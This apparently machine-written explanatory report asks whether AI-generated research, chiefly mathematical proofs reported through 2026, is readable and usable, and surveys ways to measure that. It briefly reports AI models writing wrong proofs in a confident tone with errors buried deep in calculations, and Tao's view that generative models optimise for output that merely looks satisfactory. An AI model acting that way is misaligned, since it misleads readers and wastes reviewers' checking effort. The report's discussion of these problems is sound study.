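# Whether AI systems can match human researchers at producing research that people find usable and digestible

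## What kind of research can AI systems now produce?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce original research. In mathematics they prove statements that people had tried and failed to prove for decades, and in other sciences they propose hypotheses, analyse data and write whole papers. A correct result can still be useless to researchers, who also want to read it, find its main idea, see which earlier work it relies on and use something from it in their own work, as they do with a colleague's papers.

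### Conjectures, proofs and papers

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but nobody has proved. A proof derives the statement step by step from things already established, and a conjecture that has been proved is called a theorem. Checking examples is no substitute for a proof. Every odd number greater than 5 seems to be the sum of three primes (11 = 3 + 3 + 5), but a computer could confirm this for the first billion such numbers and the next one might still be an exception. Proofs of important theorems are often long, and mathematicians call the smaller results they prove along the way lemmas.

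The statement about three primes is the ternary Goldbach conjecture, and its history shows that finding a proof is different from getting it accepted. Harald Helfgott, a mathematician at France's National Center for Scientific Research, announced a proof in 2013, as Konstantin Kakaes recounts in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics. The first version had problems. Helfgott believed he had fixed them, but somebody had to check the argument, which eventually ran to more than 500 pages.

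Referees normally evaluate new research. They are experts in the same field, usually anonymous, who judge whether the argument holds, whether the result is new and worth publishing, and whether the text is fit to read. Researchers tend to post a new paper online as a preprint before any formal review. They also submit it to a journal or conference, whose editors send it to referees. The referees recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, which can take weeks or years. A preprint has not been through this process, but many preprints are excellent, and refereed papers contain mistakes. When the startup Axiom Math recently worked through the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

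Axiom found those errors by turning the papers into a formal proof, which is written in a computer language and broken into steps so basic that a program can check each one. Most current AI mathematics uses the language Lean. Writing formal proofs by hand is slow, expert work, and autoformalization (having an AI system translate ordinary mathematics into formal proof) was unreliable for years, until the summer of 2026. In early September, the AI company Anthropic announced that a swarm of its AI agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code. By November, its researchers put the time for the same job at 30 hours. Helfgott's proof passed a formal check on November 10, 2026, thirteen years after he announced it.

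Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, that a formal check establishes only that one exact formal statement follows from its assumptions. People still have to judge whether that statement is the one they meant and whether the result is new.

### Models, agents and harnesses

Most AI systems that produce research are language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Companies train them further to answer questions, write code and work through long problems. Examples include Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models.

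An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the literature or writing and running code. It can also break a goal into smaller tasks, inspect its results and change its plan. Agents usually work inside a harness, which some mathematicians call a "scaffold". This software splits up a problem, calls the model many times and checks its work. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes scaffolds that amateurs and professionals built in early 2026, in which several models exchanged messages to find mistakes.

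They had good reason to build them, because the models of that time often wrote wrong proofs in a completely confident tone. The models would cite a known result as though it were stronger than it is, or make the fatal error deep in a tedious calculation, where a reader was unlikely to look. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician who helped to judge such proofs, described the typical reaction: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Referees learn over a career where people go wrong, but that experience was a poor guide to where the models went wrong.

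"An AI system proved it" can mean several things. A single model may have answered a single question, or hundreds of agents may have worked for days inside an elaborate harness, with or without a mathematician steering them. Jiang and colleagues argue that anyone assessing such a result should look at the entire workflow, including what people did, because most of this isn't visible in the final proof.

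### From contest problems to open problems

In 2024 the best publicly known results were still in school contests. Two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal total, after experts translated the problems into a form the systems could process. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The people who set these hard problems designed each one to be solvable in an hour or two and already had the answers.

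AI systems' first successes on research problems in mathematics were modest. In early 2026, in a trial called First Proof, systems from OpenAI and Google each proved about half of ten lemmas that mathematicians had needed for their unreleased papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved an open problem about hypergraphs (networks in which one link can join more than two points) that its proposers had rated only "moderately interesting".

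The pace then increased. By August, AI had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, according to *A golden age of mathematics may be at hand* (The Irish Times, 2026). In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On October 6, it published 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate the best solutions to many optimization problems. About a third of the results came with formal proofs. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had so far understood almost none of the results.

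Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers $s$ greater than 1 is the infinite sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians know how to extend to almost all complex numbers. The hypothesis states that, apart from one well-understood family, every point where the function equals zero has real part exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros control how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, which is why number theorists cared so much.

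Alpöge released the proof as Lean code instead of publishing a conventional paper. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the code is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than humans have ever written. On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026) wrote in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts would still have to confirm that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis. They did so in about a day, and the hypothesis is now proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools matched its theorem to the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate proof checkers accepted the argument.

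Over the years, mathematicians had proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...". When the hypothesis was proved that weekend, the conclusions of all these theorems followed, whether or not anyone understood the proof.

VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, followed three days later. It compares two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. On larger grids, both are sums of many such products and still differ only in the plus and minus signs. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no fast method like the determinant's, in which the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size $n$.

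Anthropic released a proof on November 23, and OpenAI released another later the same day, both with Lean versions. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent requires at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ operations, for some constant $c$ greater than zero. For large enough grids, this exceeds any fixed power $n^k$, because $n^k$ equals $2^{k \log n}$ and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ grows faster than $\log n$. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are far below the roughly $2^n$ operations that the best known method takes.

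In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the field, ranked the proof as the most important complexity result of the year so far. He also explained why the larger question behind it, P versus NP, remains open. That question asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Ordinary computers can do things that Valiant's additions and multiplications may not be able to imitate, and the proof offers no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computers. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that his confidence that P and NP differ had slipped from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%.

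These November results reached other mathematicians in very different forms. The Riemann proof arrived as code, while the VP ≠ VNP proofs arrived as papers with code attached. Within about a day, Fortnow could outline the VP ≠ VNP argument, which splits into two cases and handles one by diagonalization, among the oldest techniques in the subject. Aaronson stressed how little he had understood so far, but he could see that the two companies' proofs looked alike. On the same Monday, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper with a faster algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point of a network, settling a question that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said they had carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

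### Outside mathematics

AI systems produce a wider range of work in the other sciences, though people can verify little of it as firmly. King (2026) surveys these systems in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Some generate ideas. Co-Scientist, for example, uses several agents to propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. Others write and run code to analyze data, then interpret the results. The AI Scientist, a system from 2024, carried out an entire computational study, from the idea through the coded experiments to the manuscript, and then ran a simulated peer review of its own paper. A few systems also control laboratory equipment. King built an early one, the robot Adam, which chose and carried out its own experiments on yeast genes.

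King reserves the term "AI scientist" for systems that form hypotheses, test them and revise them based on the results. A language model that can write a research paper does not qualify on that basis alone. Much of what AI now writes in the sciences falls short of this standard but still looks like any other paper.

Experimental research has no equivalent of Lean. A mathematical claim depends on its proof, but a claim about a drug or a gene depends on what happened in an experiment, and a program that checks logic cannot detect whether the sample was too small or the instrument measured the wrong thing. Readers have to judge that from the paper, so bad writing is a bigger problem for them in biology than in a field where a computer can at least verify the conclusion.

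In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, which makes it easier to see the remaining problem of whether people can read, trust and use a machine's result as they would a colleague's. Alpöge tried to turn his proof into something people could read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the attempt passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The volunteers who certified the proof ended their statement by looking forward to the work of explaining its new ideas, which had yet to begin in earnest.

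## What makes research usable and digestible?

When mathematicians call a paper good, they may mean that its theorem is true, that they could follow the proof, or that they found an idea in it they could use in their own work. These qualities usually occur together in human work, and people rarely separate them. The distinctions matter more for AI-generated research, because it can have one of these qualities without the others.

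### Five qualities and how they come apart

A result is correct if it is true and its argument is valid, even if it is badly written up. An argument is legible if a qualified reader can check it step by step with reasonable effort. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but it has too much Lean code for anyone to realistically check by eye.

A text is well written, or has good exposition, if a qualified reader can easily find the result, the main idea and the hard steps. Some legible texts have terrible exposition. *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, derives elementary mathematics from logic by a few fixed rules, and a patient reader can confirm any given line. But the groundwork for 1 + 1 = 2 comes more than 300 pages in, and reading that far probably doesn't help anyone understand addition better. Attribution, meaning credit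 for the earlier work a text relies on, is a separate quality, since a clearly written paper can still present someone else's lemma as new.

A result is digested once other researchers understand it well enough to explain, rework and use it. Good writing helps but does not guarantee this. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) repeats Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and adds that other mathematicians ignore most of them. Many of the ignored theorems must have appeared in clearly written papers.

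Finally, a result is usable if others can apply it or build on it. In 1940, the number theorist G. H. Hardy gave an example of a fact that is easy to digest but not usable. Only two four-digit numbers, 8712 and 9801, are multiples of a different four-digit number with the same digits in reverse (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). A reader can check this in an afternoon, but it doesn't lead to other results.

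A result can become usable before anyone has digested a proof of it. Mathematicians have proved theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, though the hypothesis itself is still unproved. They can use a theorem's statement as soon as they trust it, but they have to understand its proof to use the method on another problem.

### Tao's five goals

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, reached a similar list by asking what mathematicians want when they say they want to solve problems. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an August essay that grew out of a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, he states the goal in the obvious way and then restates it four times. Each time, he finds a way to meet the stated goal without giving mathematicians a result they would be happy with.

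Trying only to solve as many open problems as possible produces many wrong solutions, like those mathematicians already receive by email, so solutions also need to be verified. A formal proof verifies a solution about as well as anything can, but it can be long and nobody may understand it, including the people who prompted the AI system. Tao anticipated this problem at the Erdős problems database, a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site already held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for. Some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to do so.

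Tao adds that authors must communicate the solution clearly enough for the mathematical community to understand it, and he complains about how AI systems write. But a readable proof achieves little if nobody takes it up, whether a human or an AI system wrote it, so his fourth version also requires that other mathematicians digest and accept the result. Authors can encourage this by describing their insights and false starts, but it also depends on editors and referees, who work mostly without pay or credit.

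A published result is still in the form in which someone happened to find it. The last version of the goal is to incorporate the solution into the definitive theory of its field, which Tao calls canonicalization. Over years, mathematicians state the theorem in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, connect the theorem to related results and put it in textbooks. Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable. It also produced much of the material from which AI models learned mathematics.

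Tao's explanation for why mathematicians went centuries without spelling out these goals is that the goals used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem had usually developed a new technique on the way. Colleagues learned the technique, students wrote theses with it, and eventually someone wrote the textbook. The number of solved problems was therefore a decent proxy for the health of the field. Goodhart's law, which began as economist Charles Goodhart's observation about monetary policy, describes how proxies fail: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Solved problems tracked the other goals only because of what people had to do to solve them. An AI system that finds a proof without teaching anyone anything adds to the count without advancing the other goals. Tao expects AI to widen such gaps because generative models optimize for output that looks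 satisfactory, and AI companies earn money and attention from achievements they can announce.

This shows that the goals can diverge, though how far will vary by result. A specialist could outline the proofs of VP ≠ VNP within about a day, which suggests that some results still meet the goals together.

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) points out that all of Tao's stages begin once somebody has a claim to prove, so they leave out where concepts and conjectures come from. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation went through every stage and ended up in the computer science curriculum, but its decisive step came before any theorem, when Turing noticed that a clerk following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. Tao would probably agree, since he says theory building is equally important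 and needs its own analysis. The omission still matters for usability, because researchers often take a definition or a question from a colleague's paper without using the theorem.

Tao also proposes that authors publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with the right credits. He considers a proof that no human can explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. On that view, mathematicians could be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true without having a complete proof.

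### Proof as communication

Tao's standard owes a lot to the geometer William Thurston. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston judged mathematicians' work by whether it helps people think about mathematics more clearly and effectively. He rejected the idea that mathematicians exist to produce theorems, comparing it to the mistake of computer beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they wanted understanding rather than a list.

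Thurston had learned this from experience. As a young man he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, but he wrote them up in what he called a formidable style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field and advising students to stay out of it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought there was plenty left to discover, but newcomers could not get into the field and saw little credit left to earn.

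In his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, Thurston focused on explaining how he thought. He sent course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers found them inspiring but also reported spending three weeks of a seminar on the details of one section. He was slow to publish full proofs, which left room for others to find their own, and the field flourished. Mathematicians quoted his main theorem long before most of them had learned its proof, partly because they trusted him and the experts who had gone through it with him.

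Two episodes from one career are weak evidence, and the fields differed in other ways. Thurston was also defending himself, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example of the trouble that intuitive mathematics can cause. Readers often forget this context, according to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026). Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994) that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own needs. In *As Thurston Says* (2020), Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor object more broadly to settling questions about mathematical practice by quoting famous mathematicians, whose opinions differ and change.

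How digestible a proof is depends on who is reading it. Thurston wrote that specialists in the same subfield can often explain the proof of a significant theorem to each other in minutes. The same proof takes an hour as a talk, and as a paper it runs to 15 or 20 pages and takes hours or days to read. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour. For other parts, the reverse was true. Some steps took everyone an hour because nobody yet had the concepts. The same proof can become easier to digest as readers learn those concepts.

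De Millo and colleagues had described this process fifteen years earlier, in an argument about software. They see a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to a colleague at a blackboard and, if the colleague finds it interesting and believable, writes a draft, circulates it and submits it to referees. Readers who believe it then put it in their own words, find other proofs, generalize the theorem and use it in their own papers, and each of these makes the result more credible. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders of square numbers, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing in 1964, hardly anyone understood it. Others reworked it in more familiar terms, and within fifteen years graduate students in set theory were routinely learning it.

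"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argued that people would never come to trust formal verifications of computer programs, because nobody would read, discuss or rework them. It predicted that a machine checking any real program would never return the word "VERIFIED". The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor that year that the paper made some excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He was right about verification. In 2009 a team in Australia formally verified seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. Confidence in a proof turned out not to require people to read, discuss and rework it. The fifty proofs of quadratic reciprocity and the reworking of forcing did require that social process, and a certificate from a proof checker is no substitute for them.

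### Proofs that explain

Philosophers have tried to say what readers get from some proofs but not from others. D'Alessandro's *Explanation in Mathematics* compares two proofs that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$ (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 = 3²).

One proof uses mathematical induction. The claim holds for $n = 1$, because 1 = 1². Suppose it holds for some number $n$. The next odd number is $2n + 1$, so the new total is

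$$n^2 + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)^2,$$

and the claim also holds for $n + 1$. It therefore holds for 2, then for 3, and so on forever. The argument is airtight, but a reader could accept every line and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares.

The other proof is a picture. Here each number marks the layer to which a dot belongs:

$$\begin{matrix}1&2&3&4\\2&2&3&4\\3&3&3&4\\4&4&4&4\end{matrix}$$

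In the picture, three 2s wrap around a single 1 to make a two-by-two square, five 3s extend it to three-by-three, and seven 4s extend that to four-by-four. Extending a square of side $n$ takes $n$ dots down one side, $n$ along the other and one in the corner, for a total of $2n + 1$, the next odd number. The induction uses the same arithmetic, but it works only for someone who has already guessed the answer $n^2$, which the picture shows directly.

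The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof relies on a property that distinguishes its object from related ones, so that changing the property gives a proof of something else. The dot proof passes this test, because wrapping layers around a row of two dots in the same way gives rectangles and shows that $2 + 4 + \dots + 2n = n(n + 1)$.

*Sum of the first n positive integers* (Steiner, 1999) gives a better example, a proof of the Pythagorean theorem that shows where the right angle matters and what happens without it. A line from the right angle of a triangle, perpendicular to its longest side $c$, cuts the triangle into two smaller ones with the same shape as the whole, whose longest sides are $a$ and $b$. Because the shapes match, each triangle's area is the same multiple $k$ of the square of its longest side. The two small areas add up to the large one, so $ka^2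 + kb^2 = kc^2$, and dividing by $k$ gives $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. If the angle $C$ opposite $c$ is not a right angle, two triangles with the same shape as the whole no longer fill it exactly, and working out the difference gives the law of cosines, $c^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab\cos C$.

Philip Kitcher looked for explanation in whole theories instead of single proofs. On his account, mathematicians understand more when they can derive many results by reusing a few patterns of argument. This account fits canonicalization well, since a textbook is largely an attempt to organize results in this way.

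Neither account has won general agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanation in Mathematics* describes two objections to Steiner's account. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued that whether a proof explains depends on context. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu found a proof about infinite series that working mathematicians regard as explanatory but that doesn't meet Steiner's criteria. Philosophers even disagree about whether proofs by induction explain their results, though some consider them perfectly explanatory. There is no formula for deciding whether a proof explains its result, so anyone who wants to know has to ask its readers.

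### Human proofs that are hard to digest

Some of the most famous human proofs do badly by these standards. One is the proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof was clear enough to convince people for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken gave a correct proof that used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed came from people's desire to understand the theorem and had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. Many still want to understand it, though mathematicians quote it freely. D'Alessandro reports that the graph theorist Paul Seymour, who helped find a simpler version of the proof, said he would like to know the "real" reason why four colours are enough.

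Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was too difficult for its referees to check fully. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Hales announced a proof in 1998, with hundreds of pages of text and a large body of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned a dozen referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but too exhausted to continue. The journal published it anyway in 2005. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales led a project to write a formal proof, which was finished in 2014.

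*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes how mathematicians came to accept proofs that rely on computation. They began to expect authors to provide code that others could run, confine the computations to clearly stated lemmas, and check the output against known results. These practices help readers trust the computation but do little to explain the theorem.

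The classification of finite simple groups is a very usable theorem, but few people have ever understood the whole proof, even though human mathematicians wrote it. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the theorem lists every one of them. About a hundred authors wrote the proof in hundreds of papers over several decades. Experts declared it finished in the early 1980s, but one large part was incomplete until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with more than a thousand pages. By then mathematicians had been relying on the theorem for twenty years. The gap could be filled, so they were lucky, or perhaps their judgment was good. Klowden and Tao suggest that when a proof has a clear strategy, people can usually repair local errors in it. That would also fit the formal check of the classification,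 which turned up only minor mistakes. A project to rewrite the proof published its first volume in 1994 and was still going three decades later.

Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture is a worse case, because it was so hard to read that mathematicians couldn't agree on whether it was correct. The conjecture concerns sums $a + b = c$ of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let $r$ be the product of the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$. For 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, so $r = 30$, slightly less than $c$. The conjecture says that $c$ is rarely much larger than $r$: for any $\varepsilon > 0$, only finitely many such sums have $c > r^{1+\varepsilon}$. In 2012 Mochizuki, a respected number theorist, posted some 500 pages built on his own theory, in language that most specialists couldn't understand. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week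 with him in 2018 and concluded that one crucial step had a gap that nobody could easily repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal of which he was chief editor published the papers in 2021, though he took no part in the decision, and most number theorists outside his circle still did not accept the proof.

These are extreme cases, and typical human papers are far shorter and easier to read. But they show that a comparison with AI systems can't assume human papers are always usable and digestible. They also show how much depended on having an author to ask. Thurston spent years explaining his ideas, and Hales spent a decade removing the last doubts about his proof. Even a week of conversation with Mochizuki failed to settle one step of his.

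### When the claim is about the world

In experimental science, no proof can settle a claim, so correctness is usually a matter of degree. A legible paper lets another laboratory see exactly what the researchers did. One of the main ways to use a finding is to replicate it, by repeating the experiment to see whether the same thing happens.

Human papers often leave out details needed to repeat the work, too. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which reported its results in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers described its experiments in enough detail for the team to design a protocol without asking the authors. The team eventually repeated 50 of the experiments. A failed replication is harder to interpret than a failed proof, because the original finding may be wrong or the paper may have left out something that mattered, such as the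 temperature or the strain of mouse.

Scientists and engineers also use findings by applying them, sometimes before anyone can explain why they work. De Millo and colleagues mention the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm, which programmers preferred to the plain version for years because it worked better in practice, before anybody proved it was better. Medicine has many such cases. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for some seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain.

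## How can usefulness and readability be measured?

The simplest way to find out whether a proof or paper is readable and useful is to ask experts who have read it. Researchers can also test what readers learned, time how long they took, or wait to see who uses the work. These measures can give conflicting results for the same text, and some mostly measure correctness.

### Grades and preferences

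Referees usually write free-form reports, which are hard to compare. People who compare many texts normally give experts a rubric that describes what a text needs to earn each score. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts spend more than 1,000 hours grading AI-written proofs of 272 university-level problems. A flawless proof scored 1. A proof with sound reasoning that missed an edge case or explained a finer point too briefly scored 0.9, and one with a small error that did not affect the rest of the proof scored 0.75. Worse errors lowered the score to 0.5, 0.25 or 0. The pass mark was 0.9.

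On this scale, a proof with a gap in its exposition loses a tenth of a point and still passes. That is sensible for university problems, but a research paper could pass such a test and still take its reader days to work through. A rubric for research would need separate scores for exposition, attribution and usefulness, because in a single total a high score for correctness can hide low scores for everything else.

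Experts often find it easier to pick the better of two texts than to score one from 1 to 5, since they don't have to agree on what a 3 means. In a blind comparison, they choose without knowing who or what wrote each text. Statisticians can turn many such choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers text $i$ to text $j$ at

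$$\frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, if judges prefer one proof to another three times out of four, its estimated strength is three times as great. These strengths are only relative, so the better of two unreadable proofs still ranks higher. The model also assumes that all the judges care about the same thing.

Mathematicians probably don't judge proofs on a single scale. In a 2015 study by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein, 255 mathematicians each thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated how well 80 adjectives described it. Their answers varied along four main dimensions, which the study called aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. Ratings of a proof's beauty were almost unrelated to ratings of its simplicity. An expert who prefers one proof to another could be responding to any mixture of these qualities, and the choice alone doesn't show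 which.

Another option is to judge the output against a fixed standard from everyday work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own work and asked whether the results were as good as it expects from an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met that standard, although two of them lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. The standard is close to what "usable" means in practice, but it comes from one employer and covers one kind of work.

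### Testing what readers learned

Readers can be wrong about how much they understood. In 2012, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and colleagues proposed seven kinds of question for testing whether students understand a proof. Three are about individual lines: what a term means, what role a statement plays in the argument, and why a claim follows from earlier ones. The other four are about the whole proof: readers summarize it, divide it into parts, try it on an example, and apply its method to another problem.

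The two proofs about odd numbers from the previous section show why both sorts of question are needed. Someone who has read the induction proof can explain every line but may be stuck when asked for a similar formula for the even numbers, which is easier to find from the dot picture.

Lara Alcock and colleagues at Loughborough University made "e-Proofs", on-screen proofs with spoken commentary and highlighting that directed attention to the relevant lines. Students liked them but remembered less on a later test than students who had studied the same proof as ordinary text, perhaps because the commentary left them less to work out themselves. A fluent explanation by an AI system could easily have the same effect, so asking readers whether it was clear isn't enough to measure its usefulness.

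Comprehension tests come closest to measuring how well readers digest research, but they are hard to use on new work. To test readers on a new proof, someone has to understand it well enough to write the questions, and a specialized theorem may have only a few dozen qualified readers. Comparing two versions of the proof requires two groups of these readers, because reading one version affects how well someone understands the other.

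### Reading time and later use

The time that qualified readers need to check a proof is a direct measure of how legible it is. It can also be used to calculate how much checking time unreliable papers add. Suppose that checking one paper takes $h$ hours and that a share $p$ of the papers is correct. Checking $N$ papers takes $Nh$ hours and yields $Np$ correct ones, so finding each correct result takes $h/p$ hours on average. If $h = 10$, that is 12.5 hours when $p = 0.8$ and 100 hours when $p = 0.1$, even though the individual papers are no harder to read.

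This assumes that a bad paper takes as long to check as a good one. If a reader can reject a bad paper after $w$ hours, the cost is

$$h + w\,\frac{1-p}{p},$$

because each correct paper comes with $(1-p)/p$ incorrect ones on average. In the example with one correct paper in ten, being able to reject the others after two hours cuts the cost from 100 hours to 28. The AI models of early 2026 tended to make their fatal errors deep in a tedious calculation, which keeps $w$ close to $h$.

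A formal proof can bring $p$ close to 1 without making the paper worth reading. In September 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, described asking an AI agent to find five recent conjectures in algebraic geometry and prove them. In about an hour, with some back and forth, he had three papers that were correct but, in his opinion, quite bad. For a reader who wants usable research, $p$ should be the share of papers that are both correct and worth reading, and Litt's three papers would not count toward it.

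Reading times also depend heavily on the reader, as Thurston found with topologists and analysts, so a fair test has to match readers by background.

Researchers ultimately care about whether later work uses a result, and they usually measure this by counting citations. *TastyBench*, a test of whether AI models can recognize promising research, measures a paper's quality by how quickly it collects citations, but says this is probably a flawed proxy. Researchers cite papers out of politeness, or to disagree with them, and large fields produce more citations than small ones. They may also stop citing a lemma that everyone uses because everyone knows it. Citations also take time to accumulate. The results that OpenAI published in October 2026 are two months old, so it is too early for citations to show whether anyone will build on them. Checking whether anyone has used a theorem in a new proof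 or repeated an experiment is more informative, but it requires reading the later papers.

### How far human judges agree

Most of these measures depend on expert opinion, and experts can disagree. In a second study, from 2016, Inglis and Aberdein had a group of mathematicians rate the same proof for aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility, and they disagreed widely about all four.

Mathematicians can disagree even about whether a proof is valid. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They were divided, with applied mathematicians more willing to accept it than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds after hearing an objection that others had raised. Since nobody had trouble following the calculus, the disagreement was probably about how much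 a proof may leave out.

Machine-learning conferences have measured agreement on a larger scale. In 2014, the organizers of the conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, each of which was supposed to accept 22.5%. The committees reached different decisions on about 26% of the papers. If they had chosen papers at random, they would have differed on about 35% ($2 \times 0.225 \times 0.775$). Each committee accepted about 37 papers, and the other committee rejected more than half of those. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees differed on 23%, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

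Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with citations among the accepted papers, but they did among the rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

Research that nobody has carried out yet is even harder to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, little better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text. After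 the revisions, agreement was 68% among the preferences that researchers were highly confident in.

The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had confidently scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these judgments 77% of the time. This figure applies to clear cases, selected by confident judges after a discussion, and doesn't measure how often safety researchers agree in general.

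Disagreement among researchers also limits how well any judge can score. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better and each researcher independently picks it with probability $q$. Two researchers then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 0.77 when $q$ is about 0.87. Even a judge who always picked the better proposal would match the researchers' choices only about 87% of the time.

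### Can AI systems replace the judges?

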